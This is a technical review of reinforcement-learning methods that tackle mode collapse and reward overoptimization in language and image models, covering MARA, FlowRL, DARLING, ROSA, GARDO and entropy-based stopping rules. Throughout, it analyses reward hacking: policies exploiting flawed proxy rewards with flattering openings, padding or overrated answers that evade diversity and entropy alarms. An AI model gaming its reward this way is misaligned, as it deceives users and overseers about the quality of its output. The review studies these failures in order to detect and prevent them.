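Substituting this into the target cancels the answer's own reference probability, so all good answers become equally probable. Answers below the threshold keep their original reward.

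With a flawed proxy, this limits the gain from overrating, since an answer overrated by 5 points gains no more than one overrated by just enough to pass the threshold. But MARA also removes the pull towards the reference model above the threshold. Subtracting the usual KL penalty from the new reward there leaves a constant minus β log π(y|x), which is an entropy bonus. A bizarre answer that the proxy wrongly scores above the threshold therefore has the same target probability as an ordinary good one.

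### Reverse KL, expected return or the target

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes collapse to the reverse KL. It treats GRPO as minimizing a reverse KL to a target proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of an entropy bonus. Since GRPO has no such bonus, the paper lets α go to zero, and the target shrinks to the single best answer. But minimizing the forward KL to that target would lead to the same answer, so the derivation implies that the target causes the collapse.

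The reverse KL can cause collapse when the policy is unable to represent the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* has a small example with five possible answers, of which the first three are valid. The reference model gives them probabilities of 10%, 22%, 18%, 25% and 25%. The ideal target for a valid-or-invalid reward is the reference model restricted to valid answers, which gives 20%, 44% and 36%. Suppose the policy can't represent this exactly and must choose between two candidates:

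| Candidate | Three valid answers | Invalid answers | Forward KL from the ideal target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 19%, 41%, 33% | 7% | 0.07 nats |
| Narrow | 5%, 5%, 88% | 2% | 0.91 nats |

The varied candidate scores clearly better under the forward KL. Under the usual KL-penalized objective, the narrow candidate scores better whenever β is below about 0.064, because its 5 extra points of validity then outweigh its larger drift. Lowering β should bring the optimum closer to the ideal target, but it also increases the narrow candidate's advantage. The reverse KL to the ideal target is unusable because it is infinite for any policy that ever gives an invalid answer.

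It is uncertain whether this happens in large language models. GX-Chen and colleagues treat these models as flexible enough to fit the target, while *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes a poor fit as typical but demonstrates it only on tiny models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the usual intuition about the two KL directions assumes a policy with a single peak, whereas pretrained language models have many. With many peaks, the forward KL can pull probability away from old peaks to cover new ones, while the reverse KL can move one peak and leave the others unchanged.

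*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to how maximizing average reward changes probabilities. It analyzes a policy that chooses directly among outcomes, such as final answers, with one parameter per outcome. Gradient ascent changes each parameter in proportion to the outcome's current probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). When two answers are equally correct, the more common one therefore gets the larger update, which widens the gap between their probabilities.

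If two correct answers start at 30% and 20% and a wrong one at 50%, then by the time training has cut the wrong answer to 1%, the correct ones are at about 82% and 17%. Their ratio has gone from 1.5 to almost 5, although both receive the same reward. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument and proposes an update that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement.

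The paper claims that collapse is inevitable regardless of KL regularization. This is too strong, because a KL penalty changes the objective and pulls the policy back toward the reference ratio, but the pull may be very weak. In the example, the penalty at β = 0.001 separates the two correct answers by only about 0.001 points of reward, too little to stop the drift in a short run.

The expected-return argument holds when the KL penalty is absent or too weak to matter within the run, as in much training on verifiable rewards. The reverse-KL argument holds when the policy cannot fit its target distribution. The argument about the target itself holds when β is large enough to matter and training is long enough to approach the optimum. It is most relevant to learned rewards, where the small score differences that determine which response the target favors may be the reward model's errors.

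An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the target distribution doesn't fully explain collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with either 1 or 2, rewarding both equally. Across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number. Most of them chose 1, which the base model already preferred. The target keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so it can't explain the runs that settled on 2. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers nearly equally often.

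### Dividing by an outcome's frequency

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling as a remedy, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. In practice, the method estimates that probability as the outcome's share of a sampled group. If three of eight answers reach the same result, it divides each of their rewards by 3/8. A rare correct result then earns more per sample, and the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its unscaled reward.

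This is a different target. If the proxy scores a mediocre answer at 2 when it should score 1, the error doubles the answer's odds instead of multiplying them by 55. But the target depends on where the reward's zero is set. Rewards of 1 and 2 give odds of 1 to 2, and adding 10 to both gives 11 to 12. The zero of a learned reward is arbitrary, so the method would need another rule to set it. Without a KL term, the target also doesn't depend on the reference model, and a huge number of low-scoring outcomes can together outweigh a few good ones.

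The paper tests the method on a grid whose reward has several equally high peaks, and measures the distance between the distribution of endpoints and the reward-proportional target. On the two-dimensional grid, the distance was 0.028 for both GRPO and FlowRL (the trajectory-balance method of Zhu and colleagues) and 0.003 with inverse probability scaling. In four dimensions, it was 0.00052 for both GRPO and FlowRL and 0.00037 with scaling.

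FlowRL is trained to match a distribution proportional to an exponential of the reward, so comparing it with a reward-proportional distribution puts it at a disadvantage. But its target still gives equally high reward peaks the same probability, and on the two-dimensional grid FlowRL concentrated on one of them, as GRPO did.

The grid's reward is exact, so the test does not involve proxy error. The method also requires outcomes that repeat. If all eight answers to an open-ended question are different texts, each has a frequency of one in eight, so every reward is multiplied by 8 and GRPO's normalization cancels this. Using the method in preference training would require a way to decide which answers count as the same.

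### FlowRL and GFlowRL

Zhu and colleagues trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems and a 7-billion-parameter model on code. They report an average improvement on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, better results on code and more varied solutions. Because the rewards were verifiable, the experiments had no separate gold measure and did not test whether the method resists a flawed proxy. All methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of steps, which may not have been the best settings for each.

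FlowRL's loss differs from plain trajectory balance in ways that change the target. One is that it rescales the rewards within each group of eight answers by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. The rewards of a correct and a wrong answer then differ by at least 2. The loss multiplies the rescaled rewards by 15 (equivalent to a β of about 0.07), so the target favours the correct answer by a factor of at least e³⁰, or about 10¹³. This factor changes with the policy's accuracy.

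Second, FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because answers of up to 8,000 tokens otherwise caused exploding gradients. The gap is now zero when the average log-ratio per token has the right value. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, this makes the exponent in the target 1,000 times as large and the pull towards the reference model that much weaker. Equally rewarded answers get the same log-ratio per token, so if an answer of 1,000 tokens becomes 4 times as likely as under the reference model, one of 2,000 tokens becomes 16 times as likely. Training stops long before such an optimum, but the method's gains can't come from matching the milder target in its derivation.

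FlowRL trains a small network to estimate log Z. In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced that network's output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and average accuracy went from 35.61% to 36.19%. This is expected if log Z drops out of the average update. They also found that, in FlowRL's published training logs, 55 of 421 steps had gradients above a million, while the largest in GRPO and in their own method was below 6.2.

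GFlowRL estimates log Z from the sampled group by averaging r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the answers. Apart from the length adjustment, an answer's gap is the group's average penalized reward minus the answer's own, all divided by β. Training raises the probability of answers that beat the group average and lowers that of the others, as in RLOO and GRPO. GFlowRL differs from these methods in its squared loss, its clipping of large gaps and its correction for slightly outdated samples.

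A 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, 144 points above FlowRL at the same size. Training also worked on models of up to 235 billion parameters that use only part of their network for each token, where FlowRL failed to converge. The rewards for mathematics and code were again verifiable.

A further test, from safety research, used a reward that Liu and colleagues describe as noisy. GFlowRL trained stably and achieved the best average score on the two benchmarks, while FlowRL diverged. Stability under noise is useful, but it differs from resistance to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues argued that random noise alone does not make gold reward fall. Testing for that resistance would require a proxy with systematic errors and a separate gold measure tracked through training.

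### Matching within a group of answers

Li and colleagues' DMPO keeps the GRPO loss and adds a term that matches two distributions over the sampled group by penalizing the mean squared difference between them. Each answer's share is proportional to exp(r/α) in the first distribution and to the exponential of its average log-probability per token under the policy in the second.

The DMPO paper describes its squared-difference term as an approximation to the forward KL. But a squared difference is symmetric, so an improvement over GRPO does not show that the direction of the KL was the problem. The term also has its own target, which is reached when the answers' average log-probabilities per token differ by their reward difference divided by α. Two answers with equal reward must then have the same average log-probability per token, even if the reference model strongly preferred one. DMPO thus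 evens out the probabilities of good answers in the group, much as MARA does, but it cannot raise the probability of a kind of answer that the group does not contain.

The main tests use optimization problems such as routing, for which many solutions are acceptable but few are close to the best. A program checks each solution, and a "quality ratio" measures how good it is. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems given as text and 43.1% on problems given as images, compared with 40.1% and 38.4% for GRPO. It also improved mathematical reasoning by 2.0% and performance on unfamiliar tasks by 2.3%. Finding better solutions to optimization problems depends on continued search, so the experiments are evidence that DMPO helps exploration. Because a program judged the solutions, there was no learned proxy to exploit and no need for a separate gold measure.

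### Evidence from learned preferences

In *GDPO*, Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim (2024) applied GFlowNet training to human preference data, hoping to reduce DPO's tendency to overfit. Their loss uses detailed balance, which requires the flows to match at every token instead of only over the whole answer. The reward at each token comes from the reference model, and the preference label enters at the end of the answer. Like DPO, GDPO trains directly on the dataset without a separate reward model.

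They trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on Anthropic's dialogues and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4 compared the results with the reference answers in the datasets, which provides a measure of quality separate from the training signal. Diversity was the average distance in meaning between pairs of sampled answers, as measured by a sentence-embedding model. On the dialogues, GDPO compared with DPO as follows:

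| Method | Sampling temperature | Diversity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 1.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0% |
| DPO | 1.0 | 35.3 | 51.8 ± 1.9% |
| DPO | 1.2 | 42.8 | 46.7 ± 1.8% |
| DPO | 1.5 | 50.8 | 20.6 ± 13.2% |

GDPO's answers were nearly twice as diverse as DPO's at the normal temperature, and DPO did not reach that level even at its highest temperature. GDPO's win rate was lower on average, but the error was large enough that it could be roughly as good as DPO or much worse. On summaries, GDPO did worse than the other methods. The diversity score also needs caution, because DPO's score rose as high temperatures made its answers degenerate. The comparison covers only finished models, so it doesn't show whether GDPO delays or reduces a fall in quality during training.

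The most relevant experiment tests MARA on open-ended questions. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on user prompts with a learned reward model, setting the threshold for a good answer at an upper percentile of each batch's scores. They then scored the trained model's answers to separate prompts with a different reward model and counted how many were functionally distinct.

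| Method | Training reward | Score from the second reward model | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 10.94 | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 |

MARA had about the same training reward as RLOO, but the second reward model scored it higher and it gave more distinct answers. With the forward KL, its lead over RLOO was 0.32, or about two standard errors if the errors are independent. With the reverse KL, the lead was 0.17, which could be chance. Another diversity measure, based on the distance in meaning between answers, showed no gain over RLOO.

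The second reward model is a fair stand-in for gold reward, though it may share some of the first one's mistakes. It scored every method above the starting level, so the experiment may not have reached the point where overoptimization makes answers worse. The table gives one result per method, without the KL from the reference model or the scores at earlier checkpoints, so we can't tell whether a method raises the peak score or only approaches the same peak more slowly.

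If the gain is real, variety may not be the cause. MARA ignores score differences above its threshold, which by itself would reduce the incentive to exploit the reward model. A run that ignored the same differences but left out the correction for reference probability would separate the two effects.

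## Rewarding differences between answers

MARA gets variety by adjusting the rewards of good answers one at a time. A more direct approach samples several answers to the same prompt, measures how much they differ, and rewards the difference. The developer must choose how to measure difference and how to combine it with the proxy reward. A poor choice of either can lead the policy to produce strange, bad answers instead of varied, good ones.

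### Measuring difference

The measures that take the least compute compare wording, for example by counting shared word sequences, as self-BLEU does. A policy can score well on them by paraphrasing a single idea. Embedding models are better because they turn each answer into a list of numbers, and answers with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists measures how different the answers are, although it may also reflect tone, length or a drift off topic. A classifier can also be trained to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. It only outputs yes or no, so a very different answer gets no more reward than one that is just different enough.

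The developer also has to turn distances between pairs into a score. Suppose a group of eight contains two identical answers that are unlike the other six. Average distance gives each of the two a high score, because six of the seven other answers differ from it. Distance to the nearest neighbour gives each a score of zero. A third method counts the distinct answers in the group and gives every member the same score, including duplicates.

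### Adding, multiplying and selecting

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B, each with a reward of 1, and one bad answer, C, with a reward of 0. An answer's diversity score is the share of the other sampled answers that differ from it. If the policy splits its probability evenly between A and B and almost never gives C, A and B have diversity scores of about 0.5 and C has a diversity score of about 1. The table shows the reward each answer receives under several rules.

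| Training signal | A or B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1 | 0 |
| Reward + 1 × diversity | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reward + 4 × diversity | 3 | 4 |
| Reward × diversity | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward × diversity, after adding 10 to every reward | 5.5 | 10 |
| Reward + 4 × diversity, with the bonus only for rewards of at least 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| The same rule, if the reward model scores C at 1.1 | 3 | 5.1 |

With an additive bonus of weight w, C becomes worth producing once w exceeds 2. At w = 4, training settles with C at probability 1/6, where all three answers receive the same total reward, including the bonus. If the model divides its probability equally among m good answers, bad answers become worth producing once w exceeds m times the gap in reward between good and bad answers. A weight that is safe for an open-ended question can therefore be too large for a question with one right answer.

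Multiplication avoids this when bad answers have a reward of exactly zero. DARLING (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples a group of answers, uses a trained classifier to decide which pairs mean the same thing, and gives each answer a diversity score based on how many of the others differ from it. It then multiplies the answer's reward by that score and uses the product in an otherwise ordinary reinforcement-learning update.

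The product of score and diversity depends on the learned reward's arbitrary zero, as inverse probability scaling does. In the fifth row of the table, adding 10 to every score makes C earn the most. Negative scores instead make the product favor collapse. If A and B both score −1, a policy that splits evenly between them earns −0.5 per answer, while one that always gives A has no diversity and earns 0.

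Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) instead use differences between answers to choose training pairs. In a common procedure, the developer samples several answers, marks the highest-scoring one as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trains on the pair with DPO. Their method, *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), first separates the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones, then marks the most unusual high-scoring answer as preferred and the most common low-scoring answer as rejected. For example, if a pool of eight contains five copies of A and one of B, which score high, and two of C, which scores low, the pair is B over C.

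DivPO's selection needs no weight to balance diversity against reward, and C cannot become the preferred answer while its score is low, however rare it is. Like MARA, DivPO also ignores score differences among the high-scoring answers, so a fair test of its diversity rule would compare it with picking a high-scoring answer at random.

### When the proxy sets the threshold

An additive bonus can use the same safeguard by rewarding only answers above a quality threshold. In the sixth row of the table, C gets no bonus and receives zero reward, however unusual it is.

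But the proxy reward determines which answers pass, so the rule has the same problem as differential smoothing with a learned reward. If the reward model overrates C at 1.1 and w = 1, the bonus increases C's lead over A from 0.1 to 0.6, and the policy learns the exploit faster than it would without the bonus. DivPO has the same weakness because it selects rare, overrated answers as preferred.

The bonus may still limit the damage later, because C loses its bonus as it becomes common. Without a bonus or a KL penalty, the policy would eventually always give C. With w = 1, it settles at 40% C and 30% each for A and B. This protection depends on the exploit having only one form. If the reward model overrates eight answers by the same amount, and the diversity measure treats them as different, together they end up with 96% of the probability. A thresholded bonus therefore helps when there are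 more distinct kinds of good answer than of overrated answer. That seems doubtful for long texts, which a policy can pad or fill with flattery in many ways.

### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) argue that a developer should not need a separate diversity score. (GX-Chen also led the work on MARA.) They credit DARLING with preserving diversity and significantly improving performance, but object that multiplying reward by diversity ranks policies badly.

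If every correct answer in a group of eight is a copy of A and every wrong answer earns zero, the products add up to zero when all eight answers are correct. With seven correct, each correct answer differs from one of the other seven, so the total is 1. With four correct, the total is about 2.3. A policy that has found only one good answer can therefore raise its group's total by giving more wrong answers.

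DARLING's update may not follow that total. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a standard policy gradient is biased here because it ignores how each answer changes the others' diversity scores. The bias is harmless in this example because a wrong answer's own product is zero, so the standard update never favours it. The bad ranking matters more when every answer in a group shares a single score. If that score is the group's average reward times its average distance, the highest-scoring policy for A, B and C in a large group gives C one ninth of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues' main complaint about additive bonuses is that they are sensitive to the weight. A weight that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes low-reward policies optimal.

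Their alternative, ROSA ("Randomized Objectives, Set Actions"), replaces the single reward function with several possible ones, each with a probability. For example, half of users might want A and half B, without the prompt revealing which. During training, ROSA samples n answers, finds the best score among them under each reward function, and averages these best scores. With n = 2, a policy that always gives A scores 0.5, because it fails under the second function, while one that splits evenly between A and B scores 0.75.

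In the update, an answer gets credit under a reward function only if it is the best in the group, and the credit equals its lead over the runner-up. If two answers tie for best, neither gets any. Large groups therefore weaken the training signal as the policy improves, and the researchers suggest keeping the group size n below twice the number of reward functions. A second version replaces the maximum with a smoother average that favours high scores.

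They prove that if m equally likely reward functions each favour a different answer, the best policy gives each of those answers a probability of 1/m. If the reward functions are not equally likely, the best policy also depends on n. When 70% of users want A and 30% want B, their formula gives A a probability of 70% at n = 2 but only 53% at n = 8.

Like diversity bonuses, ROSA can prefer a varied policy with a lower average reward, although GX-Chen and colleagues also claim that it ranks imperfect policies correctly. With n = 4, a policy that gives A and B 40% each and C, a bad answer, 20% scores 0.87, while always giving A scores 0.5. However, moving probability from C to A or B always raises ROSA's score, which is not true of the product.

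The reward functions can come from an ensemble of reward models, but ROSA's use of the maximum then risks making exploits more likely. Suppose seven of eight models score a good answer above an exploit, and one does the reverse. At n = 2, the best policy gives the exploit 12.5% of the probability, which matches the share of models that prefer it. At n = 8, the exploit's share rises to 43%, because one copy in the group is enough to get a high score from the mistaken model, and a few copies of the good answer are enough for the other seven. If all eight models make the same mistake, ROSA has no disagreement to use.

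The experiments show that ROSA can produce varied answers when different reward functions reward different answers. In one experiment, two reward functions were opposites, so their average was always zero. The policy learned nothing from ordinary training or with a multiplicative bonus, but with ROSA it learned to satisfy each function about half the time. In another, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems with four reward functions, each accepting correct answers within a different range of lengths. The ROSA policy gave answers in all four ranges and was no less accurate than the ordinarily trained policy, whose answers were mostly 400 to 1,600 characters long.

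A third experiment used a flawed proxy reward. Each mathematics problem had eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer, and the policy received no information about which ones did. ROSA was more robust than ordinary training and two cautious baselines. One baseline used the lowest of the eight rewards, and the other used their average minus their standard deviation. ROSA also had higher pass@k on 2025 AIME problems.

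Here the gold reward was known, and hedging across judges helped. But pass@k favours a policy that covers many possibilities. If a policy spreads its answers evenly over eight judges' targets and one target is correct, someone who asks once gets a correct answer only 12.5% of the time, while someone who samples 16 answers has an 88% chance of getting at least one correct answer.

### Tests in image generation

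Image generators allow some direct tests because developers can train on one score and check the results with others. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) introduced DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. This method computes how to change the generator's weights to raise a reward, without trial and error. When they trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, its images first improved and then became near copies of one another.

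Randomly switching off parts of the reward model did not prevent the collapse, even with 95% switched off. The next attempt added a reward for differences between images in the same batch, measured either pixel by pixel or with a learned model of visual similarity. Neither version was satisfactory. With a large weight on the learned measure, the images varied more but became overly stylized, and their aesthetic score fell. This shows the additive bonus's problem in practice, though the batches mixed prompts, so the bonus also pushed apart images that should have differed anyway.

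Clark and colleagues tested a simpler remedy that needs no diversity term. Their method, DRaFT, trains a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) and leaves the original ones unchanged. Multiplying the added weights by a constant below 1 after training moves the model back towards its starting point. When they trained on one learned preference score, HPSv2, and tested on another, PickScore, this scaling generalized better than either early stopping or a KL penalty.

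This result bears on whether a restraint can do better than early stopping. The scaled models, which are not points that training passed through, had a better trade-off between the two scores than the earlier checkpoints did. The KL penalty might have performed better if the researchers had not computed it only at the last step of image generation. PickScore may also share some of HPSv2's errors.

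*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) rewards variety only among high-scoring images. The method generates 24 images for each prompt and computes each one's advantage relative to the group's average. A vision model converts the images to embeddings, and each image's diversity score is the distance from its embedding to its nearest neighbour. The method multiplies positive advantages by this score and leaves negative ones unchanged, so bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual. Using the advantage also avoids having to choose a zero point for the reward.

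As written, this formula mostly shrinks the rewards of varied images, although He and colleagues say it amplifies them. The starting model's images are apparently about 0.22 apart on average, and an image's nearest neighbour is usually closer than that. The term therefore weakens the push towards every good image, especially near duplicates.

GARDO also limits the KL penalty to the roughly 10% of images whose proxy reward looks most suspicious compared with two other reward models, and it periodically resets the reference model. The researchers also ran it without the diversity term. The table shows their results after 2,000 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that tests object counts and positions. PickScore and HPSv3, a newer preference score, were not used in training.

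| Method | GenEval (proxy) | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

At the same proxy reward, the diversity term raised both preference scores. When the proxy was the accuracy of text inside images, the term raised HPSv3 from 9.22 to 9.75 but left PickScore unchanged. This is some of the best evidence that rewarding variety can protect quality as well as variety. However, the paper reports only one result per setting and doesn't report the policy's distance from the reference model. The term also weakens the push towards good images, so it may have helped partly by keeping the policy closer to its starting point.

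GARDO also did not prevent overoptimization. Its HPSv3 score on the GenEval task ended below the starting model's, while ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty ended above it. But the KL run had reached a GenEval score of only 0.81, and the comparison doesn't show whether GARDO would have matched its HPSv3 score at that earlier stage.

Variety can also come from how training searches for images, without any diversity score. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator that turns noise into an image in 20 steps. After the fifth step, iADD splits each unfinished image into four versions. At later checkpoints it estimates their rewards, drops the weak ones and duplicates the promising ones. It updates the model at only five of the 20 steps at first, and at more as training continues. In a separate test at similar reward, updating the model at any five steps preserved more variety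 than updating it at all 20.

The most informative result concerns the layout of furniture in 3D bedrooms. The reward asked for a TV stand facing a bed and did not penalize objects that overlapped. The researchers compared methods at the same average reward:

| Method | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 53.9% |
| DDPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method | 63.4% |
| B²-DiffuRL, which updates mainly the late steps | 64.1% |
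| iADD | 59.2% |

All three methods made the unrewarded quality worse, but iADD did the least harm. In a blind comparison, 40 people chose the best of four images, and they chose iADD's more often than DDPO's or B²-DiffuRL's. The researchers had picked each method's checkpoint for its balance of reward and variety, so the study doesn't show which method can reach the highest human preference. iADD also changes the search, the choice of steps and the training schedule together, so these gains can't be credited to variety alone.

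### Exploiting the diversity score

The central objection to rewarding difference is that the diversity score is a proxy, and training will raise it in whatever way is easiest. If the score compares wording, the policy can swap synonyms. If it compares embeddings, the policy can change the tone or add an irrelevant detail to each answer. The stylized images from DRaFT fit this pattern, since an odd style easily makes two pictures differ.

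It is hard to notice that a model has exploited a diversity measure if the developer evaluates it with the same measure used in training. GARDO's final diversity score of 24.95 is higher than the untrained model's, but the test averages distances between embeddings, which is close to what training rewarded. A different measure, or human judgments of whether the images differ, would be better evidence.

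One safeguard is to clip the bonus. If it is capped at 0.3 points, it can't lift an answer above another whose proxy reward is more than 0.3 points higher. This limits how much the policy can gain from exploiting the diversity score. Clipping doesn't help with answers that the reward model already overrates, and too low a cap leaves the bonus too weak to prevent collapse.

Rewarding diversity only among correct answers is a stronger safeguard when a program can check correctness, though the policy can still pad or reword a correct answer to make it look new. With a learned reward, the developer needs other evidence that a high-scoring answer is good. GARDO gets such evidence by comparing each image's rank under the proxy reward with its rank under two other reward models, but uses it only to decide which images get the KL penalty. An image flagged as suspicious can still receive the same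 diversity multiplier as any other. Withholding positive advantages from flagged images would be stricter, but it would fail where the other reward models share the proxy's mistake.

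## Stopping training when diversity falls

Unlike the remedies so far, a stopping rule leaves the training objective unchanged and tries to end training before gold reward has fallen far. Measuring gold reward takes a lot of work, so developers want a warning sign that is easier to measure. Falling diversity is an obvious candidate, but it helps only if it occurs around the time gold reward starts to fall.

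### The parts of a stopping rule

A stopping rule needs a signal, such as average entropy per token, and a threshold. Single measurements are noisy, so the rule usually averages the signal over recent steps. When the signal crosses the threshold, the options are to stop and keep the current policy, stop and return to an earlier checkpoint, or resume training from an earlier checkpoint with different settings.

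Averaging entropy over a window of recent steps reduces noise but delays detection. If entropy falls by 0.01 nats per step and each measurement has a random error of about 0.1 nats, a rule based on single steps can easily trigger ten steps early. Averaging over 20 steps cuts the error to about 0.02 nats, but the average lags almost ten steps behind the true value. A developer who wants the policy from before the rule triggered therefore has to save checkpoints often.

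### What each signal measures

A KL budget stops training once the policy reaches a set divergence from the reference model. An entropy floor stops it once policy entropy drops to a set level. A sample-diversity rule might count the distinct ideas in 16 answers to each prompt in a fixed set. This requires extra sampling and a way to compare meanings.

A stopping rule can also use the reward model's internal representation of each answer, which is the list of numbers the model computes before it outputs a score. The rule can count the answers whose representations are unlike those of the reference model's answers.

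The table shows how each signal would respond to three invented changes in a policy.

| Change in the policy | KL divergence | Entropy | Variety among samples | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers replace most wrong ones | Rises | Usually falls | Usually falls | Little change |
| One ordinary answer replaces ten equally good ones | Rises | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Every answer gains the same flattering opening | Rises | Little change | Little change | Rise, if the representation registers flattery |

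Only the flattering opening is overoptimization. Training is supposed to replace wrong answers with correct ones, and losing nine of ten good answers reduces variety but not average quality. The two diversity signals give a false alarm in the first row and miss the problem in the last.

KL divergence rises in all three rows, but the size of the rise is a poor measure of harm. Raising accuracy from 20% to 95% adds about 1.3 nats if nothing else changes, and collapsing ten equally likely answers into one adds 2.3. Putting the flattering opening on every answer adds 4.6 nats if 1% of the reference model's answers already had it, but only 1.2 if 30% did.

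Thresholds are also hard to transfer between models. Çağatan and Akgün's two model sizes ended at almost the same KL, though only one had collapsed. Shen's two models did well in entropy bands of 0.15 to 0.24 and 0.35 to 0.62 nats per token respectively, so a floor of 0.3 would have stopped training the first model even though it was doing well.

### Why entropy falls when a policy improves

With a reward that marks answers right or wrong, entropy splits exactly into three parts. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, give the formula (this is a different group from the one behind χPO). If ρ is the policy's accuracy on a prompt, then

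H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ · H₊ + (1 − ρ) · H₋

H₊ is the entropy among correct answers, H₋ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ) is the uncertainty about whether an answer will be correct, which is at most 0.69 nats.

Suppose a policy spreads 20% of its probability evenly over 4 correct answers and the other 80% evenly over 100 wrong answers. The table compares it with three policies it might become.

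| Policy | h(ρ) | Part from correct answers | Part from wrong answers | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% correct, 4 correct answers | 0.50 | 0.28 | 3.68 | 4.46 |
| 95% correct, 4 correct answers | 0.20 | 1.32 | 0.23 | 1.75 |
| 20% correct, 1 correct answer | 0.50 | 0 | 3.68 | 4.18 |
| 95% correct, 1 correct answer | 0.20 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

When accuracy rises to 95%, entropy falls by 2.71 nats, although the policy still gives all four correct answers equally often. When the policy instead stops giving three of the four correct answers and gains no accuracy, entropy falls by only 0.28 nats. An entropy floor of 2 nats would stop training in the first case but not in the second, even though only the second change is harmful.

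Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with GRPO: H₋ was usually several times as large as H₊. A gain in accuracy therefore moves probability from the more varied incorrect answers to the less varied correct ones. They suggest that this shift partly explains the nearly linear relation between entropy and accuracy observed in earlier work. The shift does not explain the losses in pass@k that others have reported, which require narrowing among the correct answers.

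H₊ is therefore the better signal. A developer can estimate it from numbers that training already produces, as the average of −log π(y|x) over the correct samples plus log ρ. In the first row of the table, each correct answer has a probability of 0.05, so the estimate is 3.00 − 1.61 = 1.39 nats, the entropy of four equally likely answers. The estimate is noisy when few samples are correct and undefined when none are. Like policy entropy, it counts differences in wording as diversity. With a learned reward, the developer would have to use high-scoring answers in place of correct ones, so H₊ would include variety among answers that exploit the reward.

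Entropy can also fall when the policy learns nothing from training. Suppose a policy gives two answers with equal probability, and a noisy update moves it to 60–40 or 40–60 at random. The average probabilities stay the same, but entropy drops from 0.693 to 0.673 nats either way. Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a model trained repeatedly on its own samples with the same reward for every answer. Expected entropy falls with each update, provided entropy is concave along the update's path. This holds even if every reward is −1, which should make common answers less likely.

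They also compared GRPO training with and without the baselines that reduce this noise. Runs with baselines lost less entropy while reaching a similar training reward. So the entropy a policy has left depends partly on how noisy its training algorithm is, which is another reason a threshold from one setup may fail in another.

Once the harmful part of the entropy loss is known, a penalty can target it directly. An ordinary KL penalty applies to every answer's log-ratio. The conditional KL penalty of Huang and colleagues applies only to correct answers and first subtracts their average log-ratio. If two correct answers have log-ratios of 3 and 1, the penalty lowers the first and raises the second but does not penalize their average gain of 2. When the two penalties preserved variety among correct answers about equally well, the conditional penalty gave higher accuracy. The rewards were verifiable,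 so the comparison does not test whether either penalty makes training more resistant to a flawed proxy reward.

### Exploitation with high entropy

An entropy alarm can also fail to trigger while the policy exploits the reward model. Suppose a policy gives each of 1,000 answers with equal probability, and the reward model scores flattery too highly. If the policy starts every answer with the same compliment, its entropy stays at 6.9 nats while its proxy reward rises and its gold reward falls. If it instead picks one of two compliments at random with equal probability, its entropy rises by 0.7 nats.

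This is possible because a reward model gives similar scores to many different texts. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward as a lossy compression of what people want, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may receive the same score. When a reward model overrates a whole class of answers, a policy can learn to produce answers of that class without becoming repetitive.

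In the clearest measured case, Çağatan and Akgün's experiment, entropy rose in the overoptimized runs and fell in the successful ones, so a rule that stops training when entropy falls below a set level could have stopped only the successful runs. Many of the runs used an entropy bonus, which may have contributed to the rise.

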